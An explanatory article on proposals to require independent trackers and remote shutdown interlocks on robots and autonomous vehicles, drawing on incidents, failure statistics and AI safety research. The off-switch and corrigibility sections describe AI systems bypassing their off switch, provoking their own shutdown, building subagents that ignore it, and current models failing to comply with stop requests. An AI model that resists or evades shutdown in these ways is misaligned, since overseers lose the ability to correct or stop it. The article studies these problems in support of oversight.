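# Compulsory tracking and remote shutdown for mobile robots and autonomous vehicles

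## What is being proposed, and for which machines?

Compulsory tracking and remote shutdown is a proposal for regulating machines that move and act on their own, such as driverless cars, drones, delivery robots and humanoid robots. Once these machines make up a set fraction of the machines in use in a class or an area (the share threshold), each one would have to report its location continuously and accept a remote stop command. To be permitted to operate, each would need tracking and shutdown equipment that its own software could not access.

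An accident in Tallinn gives an idea of what the authorities have to work with now. At about six in the evening on Monday 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said that up to nine people were injured (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*). The Estonian public broadcaster ERR reported that the robot left the scene before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). A transport official told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*), and added that leaving an accident in this way may be an offence.

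Starship's account is different. Its telemetry, the status data that a machine sends to its operator, placed the robot in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes after the collision, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The two accounts could both be true, since the robot could have waited for several minutes and still left before the police arrived. But the only position record in the published accounts belongs to the company whose robot ran the light. Daily Baltic reported that, according to a board member of the transport company, the police would investigate why the robot drove away. The published accounts don't mention the police having their own location feed or a command to hold the robot in place.

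Starship apparently still had contact with its robot. If it had lost contact because the radio had failed or an intruder had locked the company out, the police could have read the name on the robot's side, called the company and searched the streets.

### The five parts

The proposal has five parts: identification, real-time tracking, remote shutdown, independent hardware and an operating permit. Many machines have one or two of these.

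Identification means giving a machine a lasting code that shows which machine it is and who is responsible for it, but not where it is. Car number plates do this, as do the 29-character codes that China now assigns to humanoid robots, which cover the maker, model and software history. The platform behind the Chinese codes also logs joint wear and battery condition, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*, but this is a maintenance record, not continuous tracking of the robot's position. A code helps someone who has the robot in hand or on camera work out whom to sue, but it doesn't help anyone find a missing robot.

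That requires real-time tracking, in which the machine reports its location every few seconds or minutes while it operates. Most machines would find their position by satellite positioning, such as GPS or Galileo, which uses the timing of satellite signals. They could send it over the mobile network or through a radio beacon, a transmitter whose signal lets outside receivers identify a machine and, in some designs, locate it. Large merchant ships already broadcast their identity and position by radio every few seconds while under way, though nobody ashore can use that broadcast to stop a ship's engines.

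It also matters who receives the location reports. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo robotaxis stalled in intersections and on main roads. *Make Room for Robots*, by Lina Moe and Clinton Andrews in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the city's emergency dispatchers had difficulty reaching Waymo to learn where the cars were. One dispatcher spent nearly an hour on hold. A duty to report location would have helped that dispatcher only if the reports had gone to the city as well as to the company.

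Remote shutdown, often called a kill switch, is a command sent from a distance that ends or restricts a machine's activity. It differs from an emergency stop, which is a control on or near the machine that a person present can use to halt it. For example, a police officer two streets away could not use an emergency stop button on a humanoid robot's back.

A case from Chandler, Arizona, shows why the words "or restricts" in that definition matter. On 15 June 2026 a DoorDash delivery robot rolled into a police operation over a possible weapons incident. Officers repeatedly ordered it to turn round, but it stayed put even when they set off a stun grenade. They had to ask DoorDash for a technician, who took the robot away in a truck (Prada, 2026, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*). DoorDash said the robot had stopped and waited as designed. If so, a command that only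 stopped the robot would have changed nothing, because the police needed a way to send it somewhere else.

The proposal requires tracking and stopping hardware that the machine's software cannot switch off. A robot that relies on its navigation program to carry out stop commands sent over the mobile network has remote shutdown, but it will keep driving if that program has crashed or an intruder controls it. The tracking hardware is an independent tracker, a locating and reporting device with its own processor, power and radio, which the machine's main computer cannot command. The stopping hardware is an interlock, a circuit that cuts drive power unless a set condition holds, such as a working tracker. The condition can also be a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers an alarm or a stop, so that jamming the radio stops the machine instead of putting it beyond remote control.

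Both people and software can attack such a box. Engineers call a device tamper-resistant if it is hard to interfere with, and tamper-evident if it shows that someone has interfered with it. The seal on an electricity meter, for example, is tamper-evident but only slightly tamper-resistant.

A private car can already have a modest version of this hardware, such as an anti-theft tracker with its own battery and a relay that blocks the starter, but its owner can legally remove both and keep driving. The proposal would prevent this through an operating permit, which is official permission to run a machine or a fleet, subject to conditions and withdrawal. A machine without a working tracker and switch could not legally run. Permits without those conditions already exist. Los Angeles has detailed rules for sidewalk delivery robots, and the conditions that Moe and Andrews list in Issues in Science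 and Technology are speed limits, weight caps, signage and data sharing. They do not list an independent tracker or a stop command for the police.

### Which machines count

The proposal covers mobile autonomous systems, which are machines that move through shared space and choose their own actions at least part of the time. Cars, drones, ships, sidewalk robots and humanoids can all qualify. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor does not qualify because it stays in one place, and a chatbot does not because it has no body. A drone qualifies while it flies itself home, but not while a pilot is continuously controlling it.

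"Shared space" is the vaguer half. Moe and Andrews distinguish private interiors, public streets, and places in between, such as malls, campuses and subway platforms, which are open to the public on an institution's terms. They point out that when a robot vacuum cleaner fails, only its owner suffers. A humanoid that serves in a restaurant moves among strangers, so it belongs in the scheme even though the restaurant is private property. One that cleans a single family's flat probably does not, unless it walks to the flat by itself.

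More than 28,000 humanoid robots of some 200 models have codes on the Chinese platform, The Next Web reports, and the country's main electricity network operator, State Grid, intends to use 8,500 machines for work on the grid, some of them humanoid and some four-legged. The first figure includes any robots that have codes but have never left a laboratory or warehouse. American deployment is at the pilot stage. In San Francisco, people can hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics to clean a home or office for $30 an hour, supervised by remote human operators, according to KQED. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that robots able to do practical tasks are at least ten years away, but that it was not a bad idea to start thinking about legislation.

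Moe and Andrews give places and incidents for the other land and air machines, but no totals. Wing delivers for Walmart by drone in metropolitan Atlanta. Coco and Serve Robotics run food delivery robots on Chicago's sidewalks, where more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the programme by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. The figure people are likely to see for robotaxis, "nearly 1,600", is a count of stoppages during the San Francisco blackout. One car may have stopped several times, so the figure does not give the size of Waymo's fleet.

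### Stopping a machine is not like stopping a model

Shutting down a mobile robot or vehicle remotely can create a physical hazard. A drone falls if its motors are cut. A walking humanoid topples over when its joints lose power, and it may land on a child. A car that simply halts may block an ambulance. When an operator shuts down an AI model in a data centre by ending the programs that run it, users lose their work and a hospital or bank that relied on the model may be disrupted, but the model has no body that could fall on someone or block a road.

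Many Waymo cars stopped at once in San Francisco, which showed how a mass shutdown could affect a city, although nobody had sent a shutdown command. When traffic signals went dark, the cars treated them as four-way stops, as the rules require, and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do next. The requests overwhelmed the staff. Sixty-four cars had to be retrieved manually, and the stalled vehicles delayed first responders.

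A remote shutdown therefore has to end in a safe stop, the least dangerous state the machine can reach after receiving the command. Depending on the type of machine, this may mean parked, landed or kneeling. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the demand for independent hardware, because parking a car takes cameras, maps and steering, all controlled by the computer that the regulator does not want to rely on.

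The effect of a shutdown also depends on where the controlling model runs. Some robots carry the model on board, so shutting down a copy in a data centre does not affect them. Others take instructions from a remote model. If its operator shuts that model down, every machine that depends on it loses guidance at the same time and has to reach a safe stop using only its onboard systems.

One model may also control many machines, so a fault in it can affect them all. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, review research showing that robots built on language models inherit those models' vulnerability to jailbreaking, the use of inputs that get a model past its safety rules. An attacker who finds an input that works on one robot can try it on every other robot with the same model, and a successful attack can cause a deliberate collision. Moe and Andrews call the general problem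 a monoculture, in which machines running the same software share the same failure points, and find no precedent for governing it in surface transport.

The two kinds of switch suit different faults. If one robot has a broken sensor, its operator should stop that robot and leave the shared model running. If the fault is in the shared model, somebody has to find every machine that runs it and stop them all without repeating what happened during the San Francisco blackout. The need to find those machines is a good reason to record software versions alongside the identification code.

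### From the robot-law report of 2016 to the debate of 2026

Several of the parts appear in the European Parliament's work on robot law. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), a draft report for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots under a new European agency. One line in its model licence for designers asked them to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The line does not specify whether the switch should work remotely or who should hold it, so an emergency stop would satisfy it. The draft would also have obliged firms to disclose how many smart robots they used and what proportion of their revenue came from robotics and AI. Although Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg Socialist who wrote the draft, tied this reporting to taxation and social security, it is the closest thing in the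 draft to the data that a share threshold would need.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, dropped the disclosure duty and kept the register only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots". The Parliament wanted advanced robots to carry a black box that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions, which would provide evidence after the fact but no live signal. It also asked the European Commission to examine the need for compulsory tracking that would show the real-time position of drones. The resolution mentions real-time tracking of machines nowhere else, and this request covers remotely piloted aircraft, many of which would not count as autonomous. The kill switches stayed in the model licence. The resolution does not connect the register, the drone tracking and the switches.

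Press coverage made the switch sound much more central. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) presented it as a leading example of the urgent rules that members wanted. Opinion inside the Parliament was more cautious. Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all artificial intelligence, but also said that it was not the time for strong regulation (European Parliament, 2017). The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*), but was not binding. The Commission did not have to propose a law and only had to give its reasons if it refused, as EUbusiness explained at the time. The EU's later AI Act sorts systems by risk and does not require individual identification of physical robots, according to The Next Web.

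The idea of a permit came separately, from labour policy rather than machine safety. During his 2019 campaign for US president, Bill de Blasio proposed a federal agency that would require major companies to get a permit before increasing automation. Digital Signage Today reported that approval would have depended on a company's plans for its existing workers.

By 2025 and 2026, safety had become the main reason for such proposals. Perlo, Robey and colleagues recommend compulsory testing and certification and clearer liability in the conference version of their paper, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (2025). In August 2026 Ray Mueller, a supervisor in San Mateo County, California, proposed rules for humanoids in restaurants and shops. According to Cartwright (2026), in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, he cited public safety and health, and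 had seen the effects of runaway battery fires through his work on the county's emergency council. Moe and Andrews want cities to keep a public registry of authorised deployments and a permanent line of communication between officials and emergency services for when whole fleets fail. They also report that two American engineers, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, have argued for additional permits once a robotaxi operator's fleet exceeds a certain size.

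A search found no published proposal that combines all five parts, and none in which the duty begins at a set share of deployment. Koopman and Cummings come closest to a trigger of that kind, but their threshold counts the vehicles of a single operator. If the limit were 500 cars, a company with 2,000 robotaxis would need the extra permit even in a city where almost everyone else still drove, while a hundred companies with 20 cars each could put the same number of driverless cars on the streets without any of them needing it.

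## Why keep the tracker and the switch apart from the machine's own computer?

Starship could follow its robot in Tallinn without any extra hardware, because the robot went on sending telemetry after the collision. A regulator could simply order companies to share such a feed and to carry out stop requests, which would be much cheaper than putting a second computer in every machine. The case for the second computer is a short argument:

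1. Location and remote shutdown matter most when a machine has failed, when somebody has hijacked it, or when it has acted against its instructions.
2. In those cases nobody can rely on the machine's own software to report its position or obey a stop command.
3. A tracking and shutdown channel that depends on that software will therefore fail when people need it.

The first premise has exceptions. The San Francisco dispatchers wanted to find Waymo cars whose software was running normally, and the police in Chandler wanted to move a robot that had stopped as designed. An ordinary software feed and a phone line that somebody answered would have been enough in both cases. These cases are probably more common than hijackings, but they are less dangerous because the company can still control its machine.

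The second premise holds better for some problems than for others, and for faults it is only partly true. Whatever sent the Tallinn robot through a red light left its telemetry working, and a mistake in the program that recognises traffic lights generally doesn't affect the program that sends positions. The faults that justify separate hardware are those that stop both programs, such as a frozen operating system or a dead power supply.

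The premise is much safer when the tamperer is human. An intruder who controls the main computer can make it ignore stop commands and report a false position, but cannot control an independent tracker. A thief with physical access can reach both the computer and the tracker, so the benefit of separating them then depends on how well the tracker resists tampering.

The system's own choices are a more unusual problem, because nothing has broken. A program that picks actions by their expected results will report truthfully and stop on command only if doing so scores well against its objective. Whether it would do so is a question for theory and tests on AI models, but separate hardware can fail for much simpler reasons.

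### A kill switch that failed along with the controls

On 4 July 2019 an Australian company, Alauda, flew a 95 kg drone with four rotors in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the accident report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a kill switch that seemed independent because it had its own battery, radio frequency and control circuit. About 65 seconds after take-off the pilot lost control. A colleague next to him sent the kill command, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to roughly 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

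The investigators could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control, because the drone carried no recorder. It also had no satellite positioning, so they reconstructed its flight from video. They did find that the circuits for the controls and the kill switch sat in the same box, and that a single relay, an electrically operated switch, joined the kill circuit to the flight controller. The company had moved the box from another drone after a hard landing the day before, and nobody had inspected the circuit boards in between. When a specialist checked the boards against a workmanship standard, those for both systems failed every class of it.

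The radio link to the kill switch also ran only one way, so the switch could have failed after passing its pre-take-off check without the crew knowing. Alauda had counted the kill switch as a layer of redundancy in its safety paperwork. The AAIB rejected that description because a redundant system keeps the aircraft flying after a failure, and the kill switch could only bring it down.

### How shared causes change the arithmetic

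Engineers call a failure of this kind a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, collects definitions that differ on timing. The nuclear industry's version requires the faults to exist at the same time or within a short interval, while NASA's covers any failures with a shared cause during the same mission. NASA's definition suits trackers better. If a hard knock on Monday cracks two circuit boards, the tracker may die on Tuesday and the main computer on Friday, after which no one can reach the machine remotely.

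Some invented but plausible figures show how much this matters. Suppose a machine's main computer fails dangerously, leaving the machine moving and deaf to commands, once in 1,000 machine-years (a thousand machines running for a year, for example). Suppose also that the independent device is out of order 1% of the time. If the two have nothing in common, the rate of failures that nobody can stop is

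0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per machine-year,

or one in 100,000 machine-years. Now let some fraction β of the computer's dangerous failures disable the device as well. The rate becomes

0.001 × [β + (1 − β) × 0.01].

With β at 10%, this comes to 0.000109, or about one in 9,200 machine-years. Shared causes account for 92% of it.

| Computer failures that also disable the device | Unstoppable failures | Per year in a fleet of 100,000 |
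|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 machine-years | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 in 16,800 | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 11 |
| 20% | 1 in 4,800 | 21 |

At 10% sharing, a more reliable tracker hardly helps. If the device were out of order only 0.1% of the time, a tenfold improvement, the rate would move from one in 9,200 to one in 9,900. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% instead would bring it to one in 50,000. Even the worst row in the table is much better than having no independent device, which would leave the same fleet with 100 unstoppable failures a year.

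The best field data for judging whether 10% is realistic come from the oil and gas industry. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, covering equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors. It put the shared fraction at 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups. The figures also describe failures among similar components, such as two gas detectors. A tracker and a navigation computer are different devices and should share fewer failures, unless they are built on the same circuit board.

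Hauge and colleagues sort the causes of shared failures into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. In a delivery robot, both devices may contain chips from the same bad batch, rain may enter the housing they share, or a technician may install a faulty update on both during one visit. A permit that required only a separate processor would not rule out any of these problems.

The formula also assumes that failures are accidental. A thief who disables the computer will look for the tracker next, so β may be close to 100% in that case. The same would be true if an AI system driving a robot were trying to avoid shutdown.

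### When would a robot leave its own switch alone?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the incentives simply enough to work out by hand. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much its owner would value it. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce its plan and wait, leaving the owner free to press the switch; or switch itself off, which scores zero. The robot's score is the outcome's value to the owner, and the robot "prefers" an option only in the sense that the option has the highest expected score.

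Take a delivery robot that is considering a short cut through a courtyard. It puts a 60% chance on the owner approving, which would make the short cut worth +10. It puts a 40% chance on a funeral being under way there, which would make it worth −10. If the owner always decides correctly, the options score as follows:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

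Waiting is better for the robot because the owner presses the switch only when that avoids a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that the robot always does better by leaving the switch alone if the owner is rational and the robot is uncertain whether the action will turn out well or badly.

This changes when the robot is confident and the owner makes mistakes. Suppose the robot is certain that the short cut is worth 10. With a perfect owner, waiting also scores 10 and the robot is indifferent. If the owner wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting scores only 9, so the robot bypasses the switch. Where the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot waits as long as the owner errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. At 60% confidence it tolerates an owner who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 95% confidence the limit falls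 to 5%.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar condition with a different model. If the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the human wants. Designers can't simply increase that uncertainty, though, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from uncertainty grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

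Bypassing the switch can also be right. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The original game assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. A police officer with a stop command would rarely be in that position, since the robot has cameras at the scene and the officer may be across town. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the deletion program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

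| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by allowing the program only on the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So the assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can, in some cases, make the assistant defer less. A live location feed on its own therefore does not necessarily make a robot's software more likely to accept a shutdown.

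With an interlock outside the computer's control, the robot in the game can still act, but not with the switch disabled. This protects people from an overconfident robot. It also makes the robot stop when the person with the switch is wrong, as in the toddler's car, so it matters more who may send the command.

### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the incentives to resist that most goals create. They set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button, which go beyond leaving the button alone. The system should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should not try to prevent the press, and it should not try to cause it. Any new systems it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

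Simply rewarding shutdown doesn't meet these requirements. The system gains by preventing the button press if the reward is too small, and by provoking it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique their co-author Stuart Armstrong developed. On shutdown, the system receives a compensating score equal to what it would have expected had nobody pressed the button, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the press.

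They found two faults in their version. The first appears when a system earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Suppose the system first builds an arm that presses the system's shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which earns 10, and the compensation for being shut down is based on the unpressed case. Building the arm therefore scores 10 whichever way the coin lands, so the system has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck.

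The second fault matters more for robots. If the system writes the control software for heavy building machinery, it will not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys the shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) reports the same weakness in a simple version of utility indifference. *Human Control* (2023), which formally defines shutdown and control, also concludes that indifferent systems may build subordinate agents that do not obey. A program that manages a fleet, or writes software for one, could create this problem without a hostile aim. If every machine has its own interlock, the stop command no longer depends on who or what wrote the driving software.

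Other researchers have tried different goals. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. Soares and colleagues had earlier raised the worry that such a system might manipulate people into pressing the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that a small set of separate objectives guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber's game. The proof is useful to a designer who can build those objectives in, but it doesn't help an inspector find out whether the neural network in a particular humanoid has them.

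The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the problem to be as hard as this work implies. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he considers a theorem by Elliott Thornley that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better outcome with the button unpressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would do harm, so a system that gives weight to what people want should change its estimate of the outcome. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

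Thorstad also objects that some remedies reduce performance. For example, simple game-playing agents trained to be neutral about how long they run pass up points they could have collected by running longer. However, he mainly disputes the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down, and a runaway drone over a town would be far less serious than that. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current AI models on software tasks. None complied with stop requests in every scenario, and some did not comply even after verifying the request.

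Soares and colleagues would not accept a locked box as a solution. They warn against building a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable one might find a gap that its designers missed. That risk is a good reason to keep working on the software's goals, but the box is still worth including, because an inspector can test a relay today and has no comparable test for what a robot's software would do in every situation.

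### Robots that are too simple to resist

Most robots now on the streets could not plan to avoid a shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that it is straightforward to make a simple machine stop when someone presses a button, but harder once a system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking people out of pressing it. If the risk of a system resisting shutdown were the only reason for independent hardware, a regulator could reasonably wait before requiring it.

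Faults and intruders are reason enough to keep the tracker and the switch separate, even if no machine ever decides to escape. The Goodwood drone climbed because its controller was designed to hold the last throttle setting if it lost the pilot's signal. Fitting the hardware early also makes practical sense, because a company can give a robot a far more capable model overnight with a software update, but adding a separate power circuit to thousands of machines already in use means bringing them into a workshop.

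### Software that leaves the body

A tracker stays with its machine, but the model that steers the machine may run in a data centre or exist in many copies. Cutting one humanoid's drive power doesn't stop the remote model or the other copies. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes powerful AI systems as running across many computers, with "no single plug to pull".

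This objection is correct, and it limits what the proposal can achieve. The switch stops one machine from harming the people around it. It would not stop a cyberattack by the same software, or an older vehicle without a tracker that the software had taken over. Stopping the software needs separate controls, and the existing ones are slower. According to Axios, when OpenAI's monitoring system flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, staff have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A car at 50 km/h covers 25 km in that time. The AAIB calculated that at Goodwood, with the drone at its permitted height and speed, the person holding the kill switch would have had 2.1 seconds to bring it down inside the safety zone.

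In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. This is the closest thing to an interlock for the software itself. If it worked, it could cut off a model's computing power, whether the model controlled many machines or none.

### More parts, more stops

A separate device adds cost and weight and draws power. Small machines are affected most, because a device that makes no difference to a robotaxi could take up a good part of a delivery drone's payload. Each switch also gives intruders another possible way in.

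An interlock that lets a machine run only with a working tracker will stop the machine whenever the tracker breaks down. If the tracker is out of order 1% of the time, the machine is idle for three or four days a year. In the fleet of 100,000, about 1,000 machines would be idle at any moment, and if each outage lasted a day, there would be 365,000 outages a year. In return, the device would let somebody stop the machine in 89 of the fleet's 100 dangerous computer failures, assuming 10% of those failures also disabled the device. A check before each trip would turn many of the outages into late departures, but the rest would happen on the road or in the air, where they could be hazardous.

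Designers therefore have to decide what a machine does when its safety device fails. Alauda wired its relay so that the flight controller kept its power if the kill switch failed, because it did not want a faulty safety device to bring down a working drone. With the opposite wiring, the drone would have dropped as soon as the kill switch lost power. The AAIB considered that more acceptable than a fly-away, provided the drone was over the empty display area. A drone that dropped onto a crowd could kill someone. A two-way link eases this trade-off, because the operator can see that the device has failed and bring the machine in while its main computer still works.

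## How can a machine be located without taking its word for it?

An independent tracker can go on reporting after the machine's main computer has failed, but whoever receives the reports still needs grounds for believing them. A tracker with a damaged antenna may report the wrong street, and a thief would like it to report the wrong city. Getting a trustworthy location to a regulator takes five steps:

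1. Obtain a position, usually from satellites.
2. Bind the position to an identity, so that it belongs to one particular machine.
3. Sign the report, so that nobody can forge or alter it unnoticed.
4. Send it.
5. Check it against something that the machine's owner does not control.

Fleet operators already do much of this for their own use, but they rarely need an outside check on a machine's reported location because they have no reason to falsify their own location data.

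### Satellite positioning

Each GPS or Galileo satellite continually broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. A receiver records when the signal arrives and uses the travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 km in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second), so a signal that took 70 milliseconds came from about 21,000 km away.

Three distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap quartz one, and every microsecond of error adds 300 metres to every distance. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and uses a fourth satellite to solve for it. For each satellite i, from 1 to 4:

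√[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] = c(tᵢ − sᵢ − b)

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, and xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's. The signal left at time sᵢ and arrived at tᵢ by the receiver's clock, which is fast by b. The speed of light is c.

The method is easier to follow in one dimension. Suppose a robot is on a straight road 3 km long, with a transmitter at each end. By the robot's clock, the signals seem to have travelled 1.2 km and 2.4 km. Those add up to 3.6 km, which is 600 metres too much, so each distance must be 300 metres too long and the clock must be one microsecond fast. The robot is therefore 0.9 km from one end and 2.1 km from the other.

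A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals and transmits nothing. The satellites don't register who is using their signals, so a receiver by itself gives the position only to its owner. A GPS tracker combines a receiver with a separate radio that sends the position.

Satellite positioning is usually accurate to a few metres under an open sky. Reflections between tall buildings can make it much less accurate, and it may not work indoors. A humanoid in a restaurant would have to estimate its position from nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi, or report where it last had a view of the sky.

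### Tying the position to one machine

A position is useful only if it belongs to the right machine, and a printed serial number is weak evidence of that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, stood in at an inspection for real servers already on their way to China.

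An identification code that a robot transmits, such as a humanoid's 29-character code in China, is easy to copy. A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The manufacturer stores the key, a secret number, in the tracker's chip, and the tracker uses it to compute a digital signature for each report. The regulator checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. If anyone changes even one digit of the position, the check fails. The report should also contain the time and a running count, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

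*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which describes secure add-on hardware for AI chips, notes that location checks become much more trustworthy if the device is physically protected against someone extracting its identity key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses no stored secret and instead identifies an AI chip by small differences in how long its parts take to reach its memory. The experiment distinguished two chips of different models, and the paper relies on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two chips of the same model.

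A valid signature shows which tracker sent a report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the position is correct. If the tracker gets its coordinates from the machine's navigation computer, it will sign whatever that computer supplies, so the satellite receiver and the signing key should be in the same sealed unit. Fastenings and seals are needed to keep that unit attached to the right machine.

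### Sending the report, and how often

The tracker can report over the mobile network, by satellite, or by short-range radio beacon. The figures here are typical orders of magnitude, because products vary a lot.

| | Mobile network | Satellite link | Short-range broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Wherever there is coverage, usually within a few kilometres of a mast | Almost anywhere outdoors | Tens of metres to about 1 km |
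| Indoor coverage | Good in most buildings, poor in basements | Poor | Good if there is a receiver nearby |
| Power | Moderate | High while sending | Low |
| Running cost | A small subscription | Usually the highest | None for the machine, but somebody must pay for receivers |
| Delay | Usually under a second, sometimes several seconds on low-power services | Under a second to several minutes | Usually under a second |

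For a sidewalk robot or a car in a city, the mobile network is the obvious choice, but phone masts stop working in a long power cut once their backup batteries run down. A broadcast from the machine would still work then. A police officer nearby with a suitable receiver could pick it up without asking the operator for anything, but an officer two streets further away could not. Ships and farm machines far from any mast need a satellite link, although ships and drones also use broadcasts.

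Adding a broadcast to the mobile link costs little and helps when the officer is near the robot. A satellite link on every delivery robot would be hard to justify, since it costs more and would stop working indoors.

Between reports the machine keeps moving:

| Time between reports | Robot walking at 1.5 m/s | Car at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5 m | 30 m |
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 300 m |
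| 60 seconds | 90 m | 1.8 km |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 9 km |

With a report every minute, police looking for a walking robot may have to search a circle with a radius of up to 90 metres, or about 2.5 hectares. For the car, the circle covers 10 square kilometres. A report that arrives 30 seconds late adds up to another 900 metres to the car's radius.

The data volume from faster reporting is fairly manageable. If a report takes 200 bytes, a fleet of 100,000 machines reporting once a minute around the clock sends about 29 gigabytes a day, and reporting every second raises that to 1.7 terabytes. For small machines, battery life matters more than data volume, because each transmission uses power. A sensible compromise would be a report every minute in normal use, and every second after a collision or on request.

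### Jamming and false signals

Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so other transmissions can easily disrupt them. Jamming drowns them in noise and leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing imitates the signals of real satellites and leads the receiver to calculate a wrong position. Jamming is easier to detect, because a tracker that loses satellite reception can still report over the mobile network that it has no position. A tracker that has accepted false signals may keep sending wrong positions with valid digital signatures.

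Lost and false satellite signals are both common enough that a tracking law would have to plan for them. According to the International Air Transport Association, cases of aircraft losing the GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In June 2026, *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a bulletin from IALA, the international body for marine navigation aids, reported that false signals now occur every day, but gave no counts. Ships and aircraft pass through conflict zones that a delivery robot will not enter, so their rates are a poor guide to how often these problems would occur in a city.

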